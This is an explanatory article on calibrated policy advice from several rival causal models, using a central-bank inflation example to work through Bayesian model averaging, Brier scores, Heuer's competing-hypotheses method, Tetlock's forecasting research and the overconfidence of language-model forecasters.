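# Training AI advisors to reason across rival causal models

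## What does it mean to advise from several causal models instead of one?

Policy advice rests on a causal model, an account of what causes what that is precise enough to predict the result of an action. On most contested questions, experts have more than one such model. Two causal models are rivals when they fit the known facts about equally well but predict different results from the same action. An adviser can reason from one rival alone, or give each of several a probability of being right and combine their predictions.

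People now put such questions to large language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and produce it. Developers can prompt, train or combine these systems to take either course. The hope is that using several causal models will improve calibration, which is how closely the probabilities an adviser states match how often things turn out true. Most of the ideas needed to judge that hope predate language models and come from statistics, economics, weather forecasting and intelligence analysis.

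### A central bank and three explanations of inflation

A central bank asks whether inflation will be under 3% in a year if it raises interest rates now. Its adviser knows three explanations of why prices are rising.

In the excess-demand model, households and firms are trying to buy more than the economy can produce. Raising interest rates makes borrowing more expensive and cuts their spending, so the probability that a rate rise will work is 0.8. In the supply-shock model, energy has become scarce. Higher interest rates don't increase the energy supply, and inflation falls mainly if energy prices do, so the probability is only 0.4. In the expectations model, firms and workers set prices and wages by the inflation they expect. The effect of a rate rise depends largely on whether it convinces them that the bank is serious about lowering inflation, and the probability is 0.6. The adviser gives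 each model a model weight, which is the probability that it is the right causal model. It thinks excess demand is the most likely explanation and gives it a weight of 0.5, with 0.3 for the supply shock and 0.2 for expectations.

The numbers are invented, but central bankers do argue in roughly these terms. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, gave the speech *Reflecting on recent times* in August 2024, when British inflation was proving less persistent than policymakers had expected. According to MNI's *BOE's Bailey-Inflation Less Persistent Than Expected*, Bailey saw three possibilities. Inflation might keep falling almost automatically as earlier shocks unwound, the decline might also require a period of output below capacity, or something about pricing might have changed more permanently. All three were consistent with the fall in inflation up to then, but they implied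 different interest rates.

### Causes, models and values

A single causal model can include several causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, the gas level depends on the knob and the connection, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether anyone has put the meat on. This is one model because a single set of equations determines what happens to the meat, whatever anyone does to the controls. If the knob is at high and someone forces the flame to low by other means, the modeller replaces the equation for the flame with the value "low" and leaves the other equations alone. The meat then comes out rare, while the gas level stays high.

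Philosophers and statisticians use the word "intervention" to mean forcing a variable to take a particular value. A causal model differs from a summary of past data because it can predict the effects of an intervention. For example, central banks tend to raise interest rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation often occur together. A forecaster who had only that correlation might conclude that raising rates increases inflation.

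An adviser who writes that prices are rising because of strong demand, expensive energy and unstable expectations has offered one model with three causes. That model gives the central bank one answer about what a rate rise would do, and the adviser can be as overconfident in it as in a model with a single cause. Explanations are rival models only when they give different answers to that question.

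Disagreement about values is separate from disagreement about causes. Suppose two members of the bank's committee agree that the chance of inflation under 3% is 0.64 with a rate rise and 0.44 without one. Both count inflation of 3% or more as a loss of 10. One counts the jobs and output lost to higher rates as a loss of 1, the other as a loss of 3. The rise lowers the expected loss from inflation by 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the first member votes for it and the second votes against. They agree on every causal claim, so offering them more causal models would not resolve their disagreement.

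*Policy Evaluation in Uncertain Economic Environments* (Brock, Durlauf and West, 2003) separates the policymaker's preferences from the probabilities of outcomes given the policy and the available information. Evaluating a policy requires both, but causal models affect only the probabilities. Brock and colleagues conclude, to the surprise of many researchers, that identifying the true model of the economy is "of no intrinsic importance" for choosing a policy, although knowing it would be very useful. The policymaker needs probabilities that take account of all the models that haven't been ruled out.

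### The weighted answer and the two parts of its uncertainty

Getting that probability takes one line of arithmetic. The adviser multiplies each model's prediction by its weight and adds up the results:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.64

Statisticians call the procedure Bayesian model averaging. It calculates the probability of an outcome given the data by multiplying the outcome's probability under each model by that model's probability given the data, then adding the results across all models. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, a 2017 survey of the method, recommends it when many theories compete, as they commonly do in economics.

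The averaging also shows where the adviser's uncertainty comes from. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p). It is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and zero when the answer is certain. When p is 0.64, the variance is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304, which splits exactly into two parts.

| Causal model | Weight | Chance of inflation under 3% | Variance within the model | Squared distance from 0.64 |
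|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess demand | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.0256 |
| Supply shock | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.0576 |
| Expectations | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.0016 |
| Weighted average | | 0.64 | 0.2000 | 0.0304 |

The within-model part, 0.2000, is the uncertainty that would remain on average even if the adviser learned which explanation was right, since none of the three gives a certain answer. The between-model part, 0.0304, comes from the models' disagreement, which an adviser who uses one model never sees. For that reason, *Bayesian averaging of computer models with domain discrepancies* (2019), a paper on nuclear physics, recommends including the between-model part to give a more honest account of uncertainty. In engineering, the method in *An ensemble-based approach for multi-fidelity emulation and adaptive sampling* (2026) uses this between-model variance to choose where to gather more data.

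Disagreement between the models accounts for only about 13% of the bank's total uncertainty. Settling the argument over what causes inflation would help, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

Central banks rarely do this calculation in public. In April 2026, with a war in the Middle East driving up energy prices, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios. Inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% in Scenario B and at over 6% in Scenario C. According to Khaleej Times' *Bank of England holds rates, warns of inflation threat from Iran war*, Governor Andrew Bailey thought B the most likely but also placed "some weight" on C. That phrase could mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.4, so nobody can use it to calculate an average or check it afterwards. The scenarios are only partly rival causal models. They differ in how strongly wages and prices respond to higher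 energy prices, which is a causal question, but also in how far energy prices rise, which is a difference in circumstances that a single model could accommodate.

Not everyone who takes rival models seriously wants to average them. Brock and colleagues describe work by the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent that looks for policies that hold up even if an unfavourable model is true. A bank taking this approach would pay special attention to the supply-shock model's 0.4, whatever weight that model had. In *Monetary policymaking under uncertainty* (2025), Haberis, Harrison and colleagues at the Bank of England caution that theoretical approaches to the problem are too simplified to apply directly.

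### Scoring the adviser

Whether 0.64 is better advice than 0.8 depends on how often the predicted events occur over many questions. When a calibrated adviser gives a hundred events a probability of 0.8, about 80 of them occur. An adviser is overconfident if its probabilities are more extreme than its record supports, for example if only 64 of those hundred events occur.

The standard measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome across all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who invented the score, wanted one that forecasters could not improve by stating probabilities they did not believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain",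 so the original score runs from 0 to 2. The version now commonly used for yes-or-no questions counts only one of the two gaps and is half as large.

Suppose that 0.64 is the right probability for the bank's question. The adviser who relies on excess demand alone and says 0.8 can expect a score of

0.64 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.36 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.2560

while the adviser who says 0.64 can expect 0.2304. The difference, 0.0256, is the square of the gap between 0.8 and 0.64. This holds generally: a forecaster's expected score is the unavoidable variance plus the squared distance between the stated and the true probability, so in expectation nobody can do better than by stating the true one. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule.

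By the same formula, an adviser who trusts only the supply-shock model has an expected loss of 0.2880. One who trusts only the expectations model has an expected loss of 0.2320, hardly worse than using the average of all three. Relying on one model can therefore do little harm if it happens to be close to the average. If the adviser picks one of the three at random, with chances equal to their weights, the expected extra loss compared with using the average is 0.5 × 0.0256 + 0.3 × 0.0576 + 0.2 × 0.0016 = 0.0304. This equals the between-model variance, which therefore measures how much an adviser loses on average by picking one model and ignoring the others.

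This penalty for overconfidence is hard to detect in practice. With a true probability of 0.64, inflation ends up under 3% nearly two times in three, and each time the adviser who said 0.8 gets a better (lower) score than the adviser who said 0.64 (0.04 against about 0.13). In the remaining cases, the overconfident adviser does worse (0.64 against about 0.41). The expected gap between the two advisers would reach twice its standard error after roughly 144 independent questions of this kind. A central bank that asks one such question each quarter would need 36 years.

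An adviser also needs more than calibration. In Brier's illustration, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but unable to tell a wet day from a dry one, and would have scored 0.42 on the original scale. The actual forecasts, which varied from occasion to occasion, scored better, at 0.19. An AI adviser that answered every question with the historical average would have the same defect, so better calibration is worth little without some ability to tell cases apart.

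### Evidence that can tell the models apart

An advisor should change the weight it gives each causal model as facts come in, but only in response to diagnostic evidence, which is more likely under one rival model than under another. Heuer (1999) made this idea central to a procedure for weighing explanations in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book of articles first written for CIA analysts. In the procedure, described in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, analysts list the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then assess how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between the hypotheses.

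Suppose the bank's adviser learns that nearly all of last quarter's price rises came from energy and goods that take a lot of energy to make, while the prices of services stood still. If excess demand were the cause, services should have become dearer too, so the adviser gives this news a probability of 0.2 under that model. Under the supply-shock model it is 0.6, and under the expectations model 0.3. By Bayes' theorem each new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability of the news under that model:

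- Excess demand: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or 0.29 after division by the sum
- Supply shock: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 0.53
- Expectations: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 0.18

The three products sum to 0.34, and dividing each by that sum gives new weights that add up to one. Averaging the same three predictions with these weights gives about 0.55, assuming the news changes only the weights and not each model's own prediction. The news has made the adviser less sure, because it moved weight from the favourite explanation to one in which the rate rise looks less effective. An adviser who held only the excess-demand model would have had no rival to shift weight to, and would probably have kept giving a figure close to 0.8.

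Suppose the news that inflation rose again last month has a probability of 0.7 under every model. Multiplying the models' prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by 0.7 gives 0.35, 0.21 and 0.14, and dividing each by their sum, 0.70, returns the original values. Evidence that is equally likely under all the models does not change their probabilities, however dramatic or plentiful it is. It can still feel like confirmation to someone who has only one explanation in mind, because it fits that explanation.

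The Bank of England faced both kinds of evidence in November 2026, when it raised its rate to 4%. Inflation had reached 3.5% in September, which by itself fits any of the three explanations. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) also recorded limited evidence that higher energy prices were spreading to wages and other prices, and an economy more resilient than expected. Those two findings do help distinguish between the explanations, but they favour different ones. The committee said it would watch pay, pricing behaviour and slack in the economy.

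### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation assumes that the list contains a good model. Statisticians call the situation "M-closed" when the true model is on the list but unknown. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) explains that when the true model is not on the list, Bayesian model averaging eventually puts all the weight on the single model closest to the truth as data accumulate. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each one and a half times as likely under one model as under another, multiply the odds in favor of the first by about 58, whether or not either model is good. The adviser then relies on a single model again, with a calculation that seems to justify doing so.

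Suppose the bank's adviser has overlooked a fourth explanation, in which higher rates mostly increase the interest that the government pays to holders of its debt, who then spend it. Under this model, the chance of inflation below 3% after a rate rise is only 0.2. If the model should have a weight of 0.25, the other models' weights would shrink in proportion and the correct probability would be 0.53. The between-model variance would be about 0.059, nearly twice the figure the adviser reported. The adviser could not have learned this from the original three-model calculation, because disagreement among the listed models does not measure what the list leaves out.

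Heuer's chapter warns that people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and that they cannot reach the correct hypothesis if they never think of it. It suggests having analysts with different perspectives draw up the list of hypotheses together. An adviser can also reserve some probability for "none of these" and, for that case, use the past frequency of inflation ending up under 3% as the estimate. This is crude, but it avoids assigning all the probability to the listed models.

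Badly chosen weights can leave the bank worse off than a single good model would. Each weight depends partly on data and partly on a starting value. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), software for model averaging typically starts from a non-informative prior, which in the simplest case treats all the models on the list as equally likely. For the bank, that prior would give 0.60 instead of 0.64. It would also make the answer depend on how the adviser draws up the list, since splitting excess demand into two near-identical variants would raise its combined starting weight from a third to a half.

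Even with a good list of models, the gain from averaging has to be measured. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, attribute "over-confident inferences" to the usual practice of selecting one model and then proceeding as if it had generated the data. In their examples, averaging improved predictions on data not used to fit the models. One of the comments published with their tutorial was more cautious. In an example with patients who had cirrhosis of the liver, the death rate was 81% in the group labelled high-risk by averaging, compared with 75% and 72% in the groups labelled high-risk by two methods that select a single model. A higher rate means better sorting, but each figure had a standard error of five or six percentage points. The commenter also expected the advantage to shrink as the number of observations grows relative to the number of variables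 under consideration. A bank choosing among theories of inflation has few comparable episodes to learn from, so it is closer to the conditions in which averaging should help. *Correctness and Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian TSK Fuzzy Regression* (2026), which uses model averaging for its predictions, still leaves it as "an empirical question" whether the uncertainty retained in this way improves calibration.

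### How a language model comes to state a probability

A language model does none of this arithmetic by default. Its training begins with the prediction of text. Developers feed a neural network vast amounts of writing, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that the token that did come next becomes more probable. Post-training follows and shapes how the model answers. Developers show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score its outputs and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. (The score can be a proper scoring rule, but it often reflects which answers people prefer.)

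The simplest way to get a probability from such a system is to ask for one, and the model writes "64%" just as it writes any other text. Researchers with access to the model's internal figures can also read the probability it assigns to "yes" as the next token after the question. Or they can ask the question many times and count the answers.

These methods can give quite different results. A model that leans towards "yes" may answer "yes" in all of a hundred runs, which suggests certainty even though its written figure was 64%. The probability of the token "yes" is the probability that the model will produce that word, and researchers have to test whether it matches how often events happen in the world.

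Nothing in the basic process ties the number a model writes to the reasoning before it. A model can describe the excess-demand, supply-shock and expectations accounts fluently, give them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and then write that the chance of inflation under 3% is 80%, even if the weighted predictions add up to a different figure. The bank can catch this mistake by redoing the sum, but only if the model has stated its weights and each account's prediction. If the model has only described the accounts, the bank cannot tell whether they influenced the figure.

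## Does holding several theories make human judges better calibrated?

Psychologists have found that experts who habitually draw on many ideas forecast better than experts committed to one, and that people become less overconfident when they argue against their own answers. But the procedure that intelligence agencies teach for weighing rival hypotheses has done poorly in trials, and experts who imagine many futures in detail can end up with worse probability estimates than they started with.

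### Attachment to one's own theory

The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin made the classic case for holding several theories in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture published in *Science* in 1890. He argued that someone who thinks of a satisfying explanation grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child, and so notices the facts that fit it and passes over those that don't. The premature explanation becomes a tentative theory, then an adopted one, and finally a "ruling theory" that controls what the investigator looks for. Resolving to keep an open mind offers little protection, because the investigator remains "lovingly tentative, and not impartially tentative".

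Chamberlin's remedy was to work out every reasonable explanation at the start, so that the investigator doesn't become attached to just one. He also expected this to produce better evidence, because each hypothesis suggests its own tests and conflicts between hypotheses draw attention to the facts that could tell them apart.

Chamberlin's main example was the origin of the Great Lakes basins. Some geologists credited old river valleys, others digging by glaciers, and others a downward bend in the earth's crust. Chamberlin thought all three had contributed and that the problem was to measure how much each had done. In that case the explanations are three causes within one causal model, not rivals. So his method helps investigators build a fuller single model, as well as keep considering explanations that are true rivals until evidence can distinguish between them.

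Chamberlin had no data on whether the method worked, and he saw a drawback. People who respond to every small piece of evidence may keep changing course, and steadily following a second-best policy can work better than switching between two better ones. This concern is more about how people act on probabilities than about the probabilities themselves. A central bank, for example, can revise its model weights every month and still rarely change its interest rate.

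### Foxes and hedgehogs

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from political and economic experts for about 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He insisted on numerical forecasts because a phrase such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, as he told a conference panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026).

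According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, experts answered a typical question by dividing ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports 284 experts and more than 82,000 predictions by 2003, while Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports some 28,000 predictions. The first total is about three times the second, as it would be if WNYC counted all three probabilities for each question and Cato counted only the questions.

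Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the experts were "pretty seriously overconfident". According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, they did better than undergraduates, about as well as educated people forecasting outside their own field, and barely better than a "chimp" guessing at random.

Some experts did consistently better than others, and the difference depended much more on how they thought than on their political leanings. Tetlock called the two styles of thinking "hedgehog" and "fox", labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. The book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, describes hedgehogs as people who "know one big thing" and work within one tradition, and foxes as people who "know many little things", draw on several traditions and accept ambiguity. Foxes forecast better over short and long periods. Hedgehogs were especially poor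 at long-range forecasts in their own specialities, where they presumably had the most material for defending their theory.

According to LeCompte, Tetlock found that experts generally stated probabilities as though their own view were certain to be right and people who disagreed were wrong. This is very close to the problem of rival causal models, and in the bank's example it means saying 0.8 instead of 0.64.

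Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds after events had tested their views against a rival's. Hedgehogs moved 19% as far as Bayes' theorem required when their forecasts failed and 80% as far when they succeeded. For foxes, the figures were 59% and 60%. Suppose one failure and one success each require a shift of 0.2 in the weight on a favourite theory. A hedgehog lowers the weight by about 0.04 after the failure and raises it by 0.16 after the success, ending about 0.12 more confident, while a fox ends roughly where they started.

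Hedgehogs also protected their theories when they judged the past. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts strongly committed to a general theory were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. A theory gets much less support from explaining an outcome that was a close call than from explaining one that was bound to happen.

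Even the most eclectic experts did much worse than formal statistical models, which involved no choice between schools of thought. Where there are good data on past cases, a formula may be much better than an eclectic expert.

### Can people learn to be foxes?

Tetlock's comparison does not show that a hedgehog who learned to think like a fox would forecast better, because other differences between the two groups may explain their scores. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events in a later tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Open-minded people were more accurate, but so were people who scored higher on cognitive ability, knew more about politics, or updated their forecasts more often.

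Caution could also explain part of the foxes' advantage. Much of the hedgehogs' disadvantage came from predicting too much change, and anyone who had moved all their forecasts towards the historical average would have avoided that mistake without using any theory. Tetlock's scale also measures a general style of thought, not how many causal models an expert applied to a particular question or whether those models disagreed.

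The tournament came closer to testing whether people can learn the habit, because its organisers assigned forecasters to different kinds of training. The lessons took less than an hour a year and covered either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development (Collins, *Better forecasting*). *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported that training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with no training, a good result for such short lessons. But the course taught several skills, including finding similar past cases, averaging estimates and considering other perspectives, and the paper left it to later research to find out which of them helped. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) credits the winning team's success to training along with teamwork, the selection of top forecasters and better ways of combining forecasts, so holding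 several theories was at most one contributor.

Another possibility is to track how accurately each theory's supporters forecast and give more weight to those with better records. Tetlock discusses this in *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (*Critical Review*, 2024). He argues that it is unfair to fault theories of international relations, as critics often do, for not making forecasts that could prove them wrong, because the theories describe what happens when other things are equal, and in world politics they almost never are. But it is reasonable to ask how well theorists forecast when they enter policy debates. We can learn little from their records about whether a theory is true, but a good deal about how far to trust its supporters to predict the results of a policy.

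An adviser who weighted rival models directly by such records would confuse the theory with the person using it. A neorealist, who explains what states do mainly by the balance of power between them, might forecast a border dispute well because of what he or she knows about the two governments. If the adviser credited neorealism with that success, it would give the theory too much weight in the next dispute, where the adviser lacks that local knowledge.

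### Arguing against one's own answer

Experiments can separate the effect of considering alternatives from the traits of people who tend to do so. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how sure they were of their choice. In one experiment, some participants first listed reasons for and against each answer, and their confidence then matched their accuracy much better. In a second experiment, participants chose an answer and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Only writing a reason against the answer helped. People apparently come up with supporting reasons without being asked, so asking for one adds little.

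*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared this kind of exercise with a plain request for fairness. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. People normally find more fault with the study they dislike and come away more convinced of what they already believed. Telling participants to be objective and unbiased made no difference, but telling them to ask whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed the bias.

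Neither experiment asked people to compare causal explanations. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) came closer by asking participants to explain how an event might turn out a certain way and then judge how likely that outcome was. Explaining a single outcome made it seem more likely. Explaining a second outcome as well reduced this effect, even when the second wasn't the opposite of the first, but only if participants found the second plausible. An adviser who compares a favourite theory with an obviously weak rival should therefore expect little benefit.

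People can also make a second estimate from a different line of thought and average the two. Suppose an event happened in 1835 and someone guesses 1820 and then 1860. The errors are 15 and 25 years, but the average, 1840, is 5 years out because one guess was too early and the other too late. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked people to date historical events. Some then had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again. Averaging their two answers improved accuracy by about 4%, compared with almost nothing for people who simply guessed twice.

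White and Antonakis (2013) reanalysed the data and disagreed. Participants who guessed twice without being told to look for their own mistakes had often repeated their first answer. On measures of accuracy that this repetition didn't affect, they improved as much as those given the instruction. Averaging two guesses can still help, but the instruction may have added nothing. The original study measured how close the guessed dates were to the correct ones, not how well people judged their own accuracy, so it supports the case for better calibration only indirectly.

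### Heuer's procedure on trial

Intelligence agencies needed something more systematic than telling analysts to think again. Richards Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, whose table of hypotheses and evidence the bank's adviser could have used, has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments, including assumptions and things one would expect to see but hasn't.
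3. Draw up the table and work across it, taking one piece of evidence at a time and asking how well it fits each hypothesis.
4. Revise the hypotheses, and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove hypotheses. The most likely one is usually the one with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if those were wrong or deceptive.
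7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Name future events that would show that the conclusion needs to change.

Working across the table is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite hypothesis. But the fifth step can go wrong if analysts only count the evidence against each hypothesis. Suppose one fact is ten times as likely under hypothesis B as under hypothesis A, and two other facts are each 1.2 times as likely under A as under B. A has one mark against it and B has two, so the count favours A. Combining the ratios gives 10 / (1.2 × 1.2), or about 7 to 1 in favour of B. Heuer told analysts to use their own judgment rather than accept the table's result automatically, but that leaves them to weigh the evidence by intuition, which is the hardest part of the calculation.

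Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested the procedure on a problem with a calculable answer. Fifty analysts had to judge which of four groups a person belonged to, given how common various characteristics were in each group. Some had just been trained in Heuer's procedure and used it, while others from the same intake had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent. The researchers cut the average error by 61% by statistically adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaging them across analysts.

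Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written reasoning of fifty analysts, probably the same ones. Those trained in the procedure hadn't followed all its steps. The study found mixed evidence that the procedure reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and signs that it made judgments less consistent. Analysts who skip steps aren't testing the procedure as designed, but an agency that teaches it can expect analysts to skip steps.

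Another possible objection is that the problem used tidy numbers, while real intelligence is often unreliable. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) therefore gave 227 people cases in which both the sources and the information varied in quality. Participants who used Heuer's procedure were no more coherent than those who used no technique. Because the researchers supplied the hypotheses, these trials don't show whether the procedure helps analysts think of hypotheses they would otherwise have missed. But they are evidence against the claim that filling in the table produces better probabilities.

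### When the futures add up to more than one

Tetlock also asked experts to imagine alternative futures in detail, as companies and governments do to loosen fixed expectations. LeCompte reports that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, especially if it involved change, so the probabilities of scenarios that couldn't all happen added up to well over one. More detail made this worse. Foxes were more susceptible than hedgehogs, and limited evidence suggested that the exercises reduced accuracy, particularly for foxes.

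A theory by Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explains how this can happen. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, by how much support comes to mind for each description. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B, the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Breaking a broad description into parts usually brings to mind more support for it. In one study, people put the probability that a death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, their average estimates added up to 73%.

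Suppose the bank's adviser has 5 units of support for excess demand, 3 for the supply shock and 2 for expectations, in proportion to the original weights. The adviser judges each explanation separately against "something else". That vague phrase brings to mind only 60% of the support that the other two explanations would get by name:

- Excess demand: 5 / (5 + 0.6 × 5) = 0.63
- Supply shock: 3 / (3 + 0.6 × 7) = 0.42
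- Expectations: 2 / (2 + 0.6 × 8) = 0.29

These add up to 1.34. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.47, 0.31 and 0.22, and a forecast of 0.63, almost the same as the original 0.64. When an adviser neglects all the alternatives to the same degree, this rescaling corrects most of the error.

Rescaling the weights to add up to one can't correct for uneven attention. If the adviser spends an afternoon imagining how an energy shortage might unfold, and support for the supply shock doubles from 3 to 6, the weights become 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15. They still add up to one, apart from rounding, but the forecast has dropped to 0.58 without any new evidence. Something similar seems to have happened to Tetlock's foxes. When he pointed out to forecasters that their probabilities added up to more than one, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the relative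 probabilities from the exercise. This made the foxes' answers coherent but preserved the effect of whatever they had imagined most vividly.

Tetlock's experts were imagining outcomes, but an adviser can compare three causal models without writing a story about each. The danger is that the adviser may treat the effort of describing a model as evidence for it.

### What to expect from a language model

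If language models respond as these people did, telling them to be balanced or objective should change little. Asking a model for the strongest reason its answer might be wrong should bring its stated probabilities closer to how often it is right. Rival explanations should help when they are plausible and predict different results. An evidence table should add little unless the model or a program also does the arithmetic.

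Support theory provides an especially easy test. A researcher can ask about each explanation in a separate conversation and add up the probabilities. If the model shares the human bias, the total will exceed one and grow as the prompts ask for more detail. The researcher can then lengthen the description of just one explanation without adding evidence, rescale the probabilities to sum to one, and check whether that explanation's weight still rises.

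Some human weaknesses may not carry over to language models. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that listing ten ways a past event could have gone differently made people more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable, apparently because ten were hard to think of. A language model can produce ten in seconds, and it has no career built on one theory. But it generates each word based on those it has already written, so an early commitment to excess demand could shape the rest of its answer, much as a ruling theory does in Chamberlin's account. If so, asking for rival explanations before the model answers should work better than asking afterwards.

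## How overconfident is AI advice on policy and strategy?

The best AI systems now forecast political and economic events about as well as the best human forecasters. Their record on judging causes is weaker. Most models tested state more confidence than their accuracy supports, and when a user asks for a recommendation, they seldom mention other explanations for the same facts. The error differs greatly between models, though, and in one large test the models' probabilities were too low.

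### Level with the best forecasters

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AFP reported that no AI had won it before. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that users of the Metaculus website gave bots (programs that forecast by themselves) a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

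The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck counts for a lot. Metaculus also runs a regular comparison between its best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, now considers AI forecasters close to top human performance, having written a year earlier that they couldn't compete. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting firm.)

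The tie holds only for the best bots. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Astral Codex Ten describes a typical leading bot as a standard model inside a program that takes it through a long research process, with searches and helper models. An official who types a question into an ordinary chatbot gets a less accurate answer.

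Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relies on human forecasts from 2024 and a statistical extrapolation from them, which becomes less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects that an AI following market prices will also follow them when the market overreacts to news.

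None of these contests directly tests advice on causes. They ask whether something will happen, while a central bank wants to know what will happen if it raises interest rates and what will happen if it doesn't. Suppose the chance of inflation under 3% is 0.64 with a rate rise and 0.44 without one. A forecaster who knows this, and who thinks the bank will raise rates with probability 0.7, gives the answer

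0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.58

A second forecaster believes that interest rates have no effect on inflation and takes a forecast of 0.58 from the historical record. Both get the same score, but only the first can tell the bank that a rate rise improves its chances by 20 percentage points. If they are asked again after the bank has raised rates, they say 0.64 and 0.58, and the expected difference between their Brier scores is only 0.06² = 0.0036. That gap would reach twice its standard error after about a thousand independent questions of this kind.

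Contest organizers can also ask how likely low inflation is if the central bank raises rates, and score the answers only if it does. But central banks tend to raise rates when they expect inflation, so an accurate answer reflects both the effect of the rate increase and the conditions that prompted it. Astral Codex Ten sees no way to word a conditional prediction market so that it captures the causal claim. It suggests asking an AI forecaster about the causal claim directly, although nobody could score the answer afterwards.

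Long-range forecasts are also hard to check. Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial AI forecasters whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but forecasters can share a mistake, and nobody can score these answers until 2040. One AI system's explanation listed conditions that all had to hold, including treatments that work against more than 200 viruses, quick approval and wide use. This explanation uses a single causal model, so a reader can't tell how much the figure would change under another.

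### Confidence and accuracy in older models

Researchers can measure overconfidence faster by asking a model questions with known answers and how sure it is of each answer. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with five models that are now well out of date: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1 and two versions of Llama. They used a program to generate yes-or-no questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data, so the models had to reason.

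All five models overestimated how often they were right, by between 20% for o1 and 60% for GPT-3.5. Their stated confidence was similar, though their accuracy differed widely. People who answered a sample of the questions got 66% right, about the same as GPT-4o, and estimated that they had got 70% right.

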